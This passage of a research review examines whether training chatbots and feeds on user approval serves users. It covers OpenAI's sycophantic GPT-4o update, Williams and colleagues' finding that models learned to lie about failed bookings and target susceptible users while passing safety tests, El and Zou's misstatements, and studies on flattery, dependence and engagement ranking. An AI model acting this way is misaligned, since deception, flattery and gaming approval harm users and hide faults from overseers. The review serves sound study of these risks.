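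The late-March model that OpenAI restored after the rollback was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain the March model, and the head-to-head choices are a more likely cause. However, OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs ratings as a routine part of training, so OpenAI may have used them in some other way to train earlier models.

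Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain a pattern that lasted for months. The cases also don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for

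OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came to do. OpenAI also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The post says OpenAI "changed how we use feedback" after the April update, but gives no details. However, the version released in that update, known internally as HH, reportedly did well on daily returns, so that measure would have supported releasing it.

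OpenAI made the more concrete change with GPT-5, released the same week. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations that tend to elicit sycophancy, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, the fast model's replies were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

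These are large reductions, and the second pair comes from live conversations. They are less convincing if the tests used the same grader that supplied the training reward, because a model can learn to avoid only what that grader counts as sycophancy. The company also still learns from users elsewhere in the product. It continuously trains the "router", which decides which GPT-5 model answers a request, on signals that include when users switch models and which replies they prefer.

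In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* extended the company's tests beyond flattery by adding an evaluation of emotional reliance on the chatbot. Working with more than 170 mental health experts, the company reduced responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

OpenAI pursued growth throughout. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and circulated a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Schechner and colleagues report that in December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and that he believed the company had dealt with the worst side effects. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI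 was prioritizing engagement metrics when it trained its models. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* cites record numbers of daily and weekly users as evidence of the company's progress.

A company can reward users' approval and penalise sycophancy in the same model without contradiction. The penalty helps reduce the faults its grader checks for, but the approval reward may still encourage others.

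### Singling out the susceptible

Outsiders can't rerun the April update with and without the thumbs ratings, but researchers can train smaller models on simulated approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the replies. The researchers then used the best-rated and worst-rated conversations as positive and negative examples for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad. KTO uses no separate reward model, so errors in one can't explain the results.

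They tried four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, the user wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- When the user asked for a booking, the booking tool failed out of sight. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Some users were undecided about a first harmful step, such as trying a cigarette. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
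- When users asked about politics, the model learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

The model learned these behaviors within a few rounds, although they often contradicted its safety training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters did the same. Williams and colleagues admit that the third setting is unrealistic, because the simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

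Not everyone in a therapy conversation wants encouragement to do harm, so Williams and colleagues split these users into two groups. Most rated harmful advice badly, while a minority rewarded it. The model saw background notes that hinted at which group a user belonged to. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful advice while treating the rest properly. The result held even when the notes distinguished the groups by details other than gullibility.

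An example shows why training favours this. Suppose honest advice gets a thumbs up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. If 2% of users are susceptible, the approval rates are:

| What the chatbot does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| gives everyone honest advice | 78.8% |
| encourages everyone | 11.6% |
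| encourages only the susceptible users | 80.2% |

A chatbot does best by being honest with everyone if it can't tell which users are susceptible. If it can, it gains 1.4 points by harming those users, and an A/B test that counts thumbs ratings would record this as an improvement.

Standard safety tests mostly failed to detect the change. Models trained to please susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. The tests probably missed the change because their prompts lacked the cues that triggered the harmful advice. Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either, because the model nearly always justified the advice as good for the user.

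Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing in data from existing safety datasets, had little effect on the harmful advice even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on the public safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

The second approach used GPT-4o mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather, which the judge seldom flagged as harmful. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge caught most of the bad replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline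 ones that got through.

### Moloch's Bargain

Approval can also teach a model to misstate facts even when nobody has designed the audience to reward harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions of every text. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them, and that model trained on the majority's choice. A second training method, text feedback, also taught the model to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

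El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for misstatements. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against the original.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Misstatements before | Misstatements after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
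| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misstatements increased in five of the six rows, even though the models were prompted to stay truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned silicone. The simulated audience saw only the competing messages, so invented details could attract votes without being detected.

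El and Zou's headline figures make the pattern look stronger than it is. They report that 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, that 4.9% more votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and that 7.5% more engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. Only the social media figures all come from a single trained model. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with the changes in honesty and rhetoric from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points. The sales figures combine results from the two training methods.

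Some of the percentages also describe very few messages. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches out of 1,024. The 188.6% rise is more serious, from about 17 posts to 49. If each message counts as an independent trial, this is the only increase in the table that is clearly too large to be chance, and the fall in Llama's social media misstatements is borderline. However, the direction was fairly consistent, with behaviour getting worse in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and all five kinds of bad behaviour that El and Zou measured.

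The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by a biography. The trained models won at least as many contests on average. Populist rhetoric still rose by an average of 19.3% and deceptive marketing by an average of 18.0%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%.

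### Would real users teach the same lessons?

El and Zou checked the simulation against people for one of their models, Llama. Participants compared sales pitches from the original and trained versions and chose the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. For sales pitches, the simulated audience was a good guide to which wording people would prefer.

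This doesn't show that people rewarded the misstatements. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, barely more than before training, so most of the gain must have come from something else in the wording. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims. A buyer whose silicone case turns out to be plastic can return it and leave a bad review.

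The inference from Williams and colleagues' work is harder to test because they decided which simulated users would reward harm. Their experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback, but not how many real users give it. They reply that the number hardly matters, since 2% was enough. They did not test their models on real users, which they say would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

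Their reply is reasonable, but the simulated users rated every conversation. If real users rarely rate replies, that protects a small product more than a large one. At Cider Chat's rate of 0.6% of replies, a million replies would produce only about 120 ratings from a susceptible 2% of users, which may be too few for a model to learn from. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and at that rate even one reply to each would produce about 60,000 such ratings a week.

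There is evidence that training on real users' approval can give assistants unwanted habits. Meta's assistant, trained on users' heart reactions, learned to say goodbye too often, and GPT-4o learned to flatter, although OpenAI also names other causes. Neither case shows an assistant singling out susceptible users. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. But companion apps also attract lonely people and intimate conversations, which could explain these cases even if the training had no effect.

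Thumbs data also contain useful complaints. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and a company that ignored the button would lose an easy way to find wrong answers and broken features. In experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, users' corrections helped models repair their replies. These benefits are a good reason to collect thumbs data, but a weaker reason to use them directly as a reward.

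In the simulated bookings, users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant told them that the booking had failed. The fault was in the booking tool, but the bad rating went to the assistant's honest reply. An engineer who read these complaints would have repaired the tool, whereas training on them taught the model to hide the fault.

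## Do people give high ratings to the replies that serve them well?

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments rewarded whatever the researchers designed them to. To test real people's judgement, a study has to measure how much they approved of a reply and how the reply affected something they care about, such as a quarrel, their mood or the accuracy of their beliefs. Logs of real conversations include approval but rarely these effects. Experiments can measure both, though often only for volunteers and over a few weeks.

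### Thumbs on real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might weaken people's control over their own lives. They call this disempowerment and distinguish three kinds:

- In reality distortion, the user comes to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms that colleagues are spying on them.
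- In value judgment distortion, the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- In action distortion, the user hands over a personal decision, for example by sending a romantic message exactly as Claude wrote it.

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant ones, such as ordinary coding help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set that people had also graded, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of the human grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a grade of "moderate" passes whether the person chose "mild", "moderate" or "severe".

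The grades describe the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user values or does next. For example, a man who sends his sister a message that Claude wrote may agree with all of it. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the potential for harm was severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

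Sharma and colleagues also graded about 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern held in every subject area, so it doesn't arise just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

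This is still a correlation. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Many of the worrying conversations ran to dozens of exchanges. Users who disliked the replies would probably have left sooner, so some of the extra approval may exist because the users who stayed were those who liked the replies.

Even if the effect is real, a company could easily miss it. By Anthropic's figures, about 0.5% of conversations have moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. If the thumbs-up rate in those conversations were 5 percentage points higher than it would be with careful replies, the overall rate would rise by only 0.025 points, which an A/B test would hardly detect. A reward model could still learn the pattern because it scores each reply separately.

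### When users regret what they did

Some transcripts contained signs that the user had already acted on a distortion. People told Claude "I should have listened to my intuition" or "you made me do stupid things", often after sending a partner or relative a message it had drafted. The share of thumbs-up was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, even though some had ended relationships or confronted people because of those beliefs.

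The method partly explains the fall in ratings. Claude Opus looked for expressions of regret, among other signs, and someone who has just blamed the chatbot is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The sample may also be small. Signs of regretted or mistaken actions appeared in 0.018% of the December conversations. At that rate, 500,000 conversations would include only about 90 cases, although the rate may be higher among rated conversations.

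Collecting ratings later is less likely to correct the ratings of replies that support false beliefs. A woman who regrets sending a text message can change her mind about the advice behind it, but one who still believes that her neighbours are following her has no reason to reconsider a reply that agreed with her.

### Does a trained preference model do better?

Companies rarely train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of reward model that ordinary RLHF uses. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Opus wrote 3,600 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering the user, and the researchers kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model to choose among them by best-of-N selection.

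Letting the preference model choose from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones it picked. It therefore didn't favor these replies as users' thumbs ratings did, but it didn't filter them out either. By comparison, a rule that always picks a harmless reply when there is one would pick fewer harmful replies as it has more to choose from. If half of the replies to a prompt were harmful, choosing from four would leave a harmful reply only about 6% of the time.

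Claude Opus also labelled the replies, and its labels were noisy. It sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and sometimes chose a label because of a phrase such as "but you know best". Random labelling errors would hide a real preference in either direction, so the flat result is only modest evidence that the preference model was neutral. The experiment also didn't test a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which might have behaved differently.

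### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) experimentally varied whether replies backed the user in a personal conflict. They measured the effect on both approval and outcomes among 2,405 American participants.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of their conduct or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants spent eight turns talking to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own past. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

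The table shows how much higher or lower the average answer was, on scales from 1 to 7, when the reply took the user's side.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality | Intention to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
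| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

"Willingness to repair" combines apologising, trying to make things better and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, the agreeable chatbot reduced this willingness by about 10% and raised people's belief that they were right by about 25%. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with three-quarters of the others.

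Neither a warm tone nor the supposed author changed these effects on people's judgement. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. One possible reason for the influence is that the agreeable replies mentioned the other person less often.

This is a clear case of proxy divergence if making up would have been good for the participants. The experiments leave some doubt about that, because someone whose friend had treated them badly may be right to apologise less. Reddit's readers had given a verdict on the imagined disputes, but the participants had nothing at stake in them. Participants did have a real stake in the live chat, but those conflicts came with no verdict, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones.

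The experiments also had no neutral chatbot. They compared a flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of the user, so the differences in results combine the effects of flattery and blame. If a neutral chatbot would have left people halfway between the two, flattery accounts for only half of each difference. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a fair middle condition hard to build. They also measured intentions on the same day, so we don't know how many participants later apologised or came back to the chatbot.

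Agreeable replies like these are common in ordinary use. Those in the imagined disputes came from a version of GPT-4o that had no special instructions and predates the update OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 models 2,000 forum posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 51% of a model's replies sided with the poster.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

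A single conversation can't show whether people's approval lasts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They built five versions of Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to very friendly, using a steering vector, which is a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a version and to either emotional topics or British politics.

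Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after each conversation. Over the month, the friendly versions scored 7.4 points higher than the cold ones for being engaging and 5.4 points higher for being likeable, but no higher for being helpful. Their lead for being engaging shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, because people came to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. A reward model trained on first-session ratings would therefore have overstated the long-run appeal of friendliness nearly threefold, though ratings from the end of the month would still have favoured the friendly versions.

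Kirk and colleagues contrast this "liking" with "wanting", the desire to continue whether or not one enjoys it. They mainly measured how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the friendly versions and grew slightly faster over the month. People who had used those versions were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on liking. Most of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and sadness about an ending is different from craving. Kirk and colleagues also gave participants the option of spending extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% accepted. The rate was about the same for the friendly and cold versions overall. Because everyone followed a fixed schedule, the trial can't show whether friendliness would have made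 people talk longer.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning they wanted the chatbot more over time but liked it less. This figure could reflect chance, because the study sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and wanting each rose or fell, and random changes would put about 25% in each group. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more fell into this group. When friendly versions were combined with emotional topics, there was one more for every 11 people.

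Friendly versions improved people's mood just after a conversation by about 2.5 points, but this benefit faded over the month, and friendliness had no detectable effect on their health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into two scores. The estimated effect of friendliness was 0.00 standard deviations on the emotional score (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on the social score (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average effect in either direction. Sharma and colleagues mention another randomised trial, by Luettgau and colleagues, that also found no lasting benefit to well-being.

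The friendlier chatbot therefore left the average user no worse off, not counting what else they might have done with the time. But the higher ratings for friendliness came with no measured gain.

### Time spent with ChatGPT

Engagement metrics count use rather than ratings. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or free topics. Participants chose how long to talk, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day.

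The study found a correlation between heavy use and loneliness, though it is often summed up as showing that heavy use makes people lonely. The first three rows of the table compare randomly assigned groups, while the last compares people who chose to talk for different amounts of time. The figures are regression coefficients, and higher values mean more loneliness, dependence or problematic use.

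| Comparison | Minutes per day | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice vs text | 5.56 vs 4.35 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice vs text | 6.16 vs 4.35 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal vs free topics | 5.12 vs 6.02 | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day (not random) | – | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

People who talked to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. The analysis allowed for how lonely they were at the start, but not for later events in their lives. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot has no effect.

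The random comparisons partly suggest the opposite. The engaging voice drew the most use, yet its users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. For a company choosing between designs, this comparison matters more than the one between light and heavy users, because training changes the chatbot rather than its users.

Controlling for time spent talking weakens the randomized comparison. A text user who talked for six minutes a day was well above the text average of 4.35, while an engaging-voice user who did the same was about average. The adjustment therefore compares unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, and keen users may be more dependent whatever the design. If talking for longer itself increases dependence, the adjustment also removes from the estimate some of the harm that the engaging voice causes by holding people's attention.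 Comparing the groups without adjusting for time would avoid both problems, but the trial's main regressions all control for it.

The trial also cannot show whether ChatGPT itself made people more or less lonely, because it had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but the time of year could explain both changes.

Fang and colleagues also asked participants at the end of the study what they thought of the chatbot. Those who trusted it more, or saw it as a friend, tended to be more dependent on it, while those who felt it understood and cared about their troubles tended to socialise more with other people. These are also correlations, but they suggest that different kinds of approval go with different outcomes.

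Averages may also hide the people most affected. A companion study of ChatGPT's wider use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. A trial of ordinary volunteers would include few such users.

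### Results the rater cannot see

Satisfaction ratings can also fail to track success in practical tasks, where nobody wants flattery or company. In an experiment reported in *GAUGE* (2026), three annotators rated their satisfaction with 150 transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. The annotators agreed well with one another, but when a successful transcript was compared with a failed one, the successful one had the higher rating only 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. An AI judge that knew the rules the agent had to follow reached 73% on a different set of transcripts.

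The annotators were reading about someone else's problem and saw only a polite confirmation, whereas a customer whose refund never arrives will eventually find out and may then rate the agent very differently. The result therefore applies most strongly to ratings that a company collects as soon as a conversation ends.

Specialist topics pose a similar problem because users may not know enough to spot a mistake. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined chatbots' answers to questions about abuse through technology, such as a partner secretly tracking someone's phone. Participants rated how confident they would feel following each answer and how difficult it would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those with faults. However, participants agreed poorly with one another,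 which makes a real difference harder to detect, so they may still have noticed some faults.

### When approval and benefit agree

Some of the same evidence suggests that people's ratings can be useful if they are asked the right question. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the topics of conversation as well as varying the chatbot's friendliness. People who discussed emotional matters rated the chatbot 2.1 points more likeable than those who discussed politics, but 4.3 points less helpful. After a month, their emotional health was also slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. The group with the better outcome therefore gave higher ratings for helpfulness but lower ratings for likeability.

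People again rated the friendly versions as more likeable but no more helpful, and those versions did not improve well-being. A reward trained on helpfulness ratings instead of likeability ratings would have matched the health results in both comparisons.

That is encouraging, but it rests on only two comparisons, and the difference in health was tiny. It also doesn't mean a chatbot should steer someone who wants to talk about a divorce toward politics. Kirk and colleagues compared group averages, which can't show whether the people who found the chatbot most helpful were the ones who benefited.

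Sharma and colleagues' results also offer some support, since people gave lower ratings when they recognised that they had acted against their values. Like the users whose corrections Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, these people were responding to a result they could see.

Most of the human studies may look so unfavourable to approval because they concentrate on personal advice and companionship, where flattery and attachment are most likely to interfere. About 40% of the Claude conversations in Sharma and colleagues' December sample involved software development, where users can often run the code before rating it. Approval is probably a better guide there, though these studies didn't measure how closely it matches whether the code works.

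How much a user's approval reveals about whether a reply served them well depends on more than whether the request concerns work or private life. A programmer who asks whether a function runs can check the answer, but one who asks whether their design is brilliant has the same reasons to enjoy flattery as someone in a quarrel. The table sorts common requests by how much approval is likely to reveal. Its first row is based more on reasoning than on direct measurement.

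| Request | How well approval reflects benefit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code to run, or an answer in a set format | Probably well | The user can check the result before rating it |
| A refund or booking by an AI agent | Poorly until the result is known | In *GAUGE*, satisfaction did not track success |
| Expert advice on an unfamiliar danger | Probably poorly | The user may not recognise a faulty answer |
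| A verdict on the user's own conduct | Misleading | Cheng and colleagues found higher ratings for replies that took the user's side |
| Confirmation of a suspicion | Misleading, perhaps even later | In Sharma and colleagues' data, people who kept a false belief kept approving |
| Company or emotional support | Depends on the question | In Kirk and colleagues' trial, helpfulness was a better guide than likeability |

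## What do experiments on social feeds and recommendations show?

Social networks were ranking posts by predicted engagement long before anyone trained a chatbot on heart reactions, and researchers have tested the effects of this ranking on far more people. A feed only reorders existing posts, so these tests reveal little about overoptimisation in chatbots. They are more useful for studying proxy divergence, because a post can hold people's attention even if they didn't want to see it.

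### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts this ranking chose with the latest posts from the accounts each user followed. The researchers asked 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the top ten posts from their ranked timeline. At the same time, the researchers fetched the top ten posts from each user's chronological timeline through Twitter's API. The users then saw all the posts mixed together in random order and reported what each author seemed to feel, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

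The ranked posts were angrier than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political posts. If anger scores followed a bell curve, a political post from the ranked timeline would be angrier than one from the chronological timeline about 70% of the time. Ranked political posts also expressed more hostility toward the other side (0.24 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about it (0.17). Readers felt angrier after ranked posts but also slightly happier (0.12), so the ranking seems to have favoured emotional posts in general.

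Overall, users wanted the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the ranked political posts less (−0.18). Twitter's A/B tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so a ranking that increased engagement also chose political posts that users said they wanted less. The ranked timeline also included posts from accounts that users didn't follow, which may explain part of the gap.

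Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on stated preference by keeping the ten posts, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. These posts expressed less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility than those in the engagement timeline. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping posts that attacked the user's own side. Posts attacking the other side were about as common as before, and posts from the other side became rarer.

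One possible remedy is to change how ties between posts are broken. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many posts tied, and the simulation broke ties at random. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply without giving readers more posts from their own side. This didn't lower the stated preference score, because the tied posts had the same score. The simulation had only twenty posts to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it can't show what a platform could achieve with thousands.

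In a later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unfollowed accounts by looking only at posts from accounts that 715 American users followed, and at which of these posts X promoted. They asked users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with those that X promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

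How users engaged with the posts may explain this. The posts they liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people reply to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike and X then shows them similar posts. But replies made up only 6.8% of the 961 recorded actions, or about 65 in all, and nobody has tested the loop by experiment. People may also want to read posts that express values they don't share.

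### What platforms' own experiments found

Platforms can run longer experiments than outsiders. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) gathered the public evidence on these experiments and the views of 18 workshop participants from seven platforms and several research groups. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

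Platforms rank posts by quality scores as well as engagement. These scores raise or lower a post regardless of who is reading it, for example because it is clickbait. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer quality scores. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube also saw a short-term effect reverse when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered and risen after three months.

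Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after an experiment of one or two weeks. Results over that period would have led Facebook to drop its quality scores and YouTube to keep its trashy videos.

These two results are important but not very firm. The first comes from leaked documents and a journalist's book, the second from a YouTube executive quoted in a business book, and neither has a margin of error. Companies also have reasons to publicise cases where doing the right thing helped the business. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that quality scores often improve retention. Several platforms said the same of at least one model that predicts users' survey answers, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for that claim.

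Participants also reported that posts with high predicted engagement tend to be of lower quality, especially on politics and health. This is hard to check from the posts that users see, because the way a feed selects posts can produce the same pattern. Suppose quality and predicted engagement are unrelated, and a feed shows a post only if the sum of its two scores is high enough. A low-quality post then needs high predicted engagement to be shown, while a high-quality one doesn't, so the two scores will be negatively correlated among the posts shown. An internal Facebook analysis nevertheless found that posts with very wide reach were more often ones that users had called "bad for the world".

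Platform changes typically shift broad measures, such as well-being and polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months, though they sometimes change answers to narrow questions about particular experiences. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a large ranking change meant to favour "meaningful social interactions". It found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone six months without it. Hiding the number of likes on Instagram reduced reports of unfavourable comparisons with other people by 2%, but had no effect on well-being.

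### Time people would rather not spend

Platforms judge rankings by retention, but people also keep returning to things they wish they used less. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that measured how much use is of this kind. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

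Some participants could set daily time limits on their own phones that took effect the next day. 89% used the feature without being paid to, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they had expected to choose well in the moment.

In another part of the experiment, participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted, and six weeks later it was still 12 minutes a day lower than other participants'. Use is therefore partly a habit, since scrolling one day makes people more likely to scroll the next.

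Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes a day less. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model, the impulsive system adds this time. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), also reports that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, which contradicts Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that users foresee what a visit will be worth.

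Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. That 13% must account for at least 27% of all the unwanted time. A reward model trained on minutes would treat all of this time as evidence of what people like, and would learn most from the people with the worst self-control problems.

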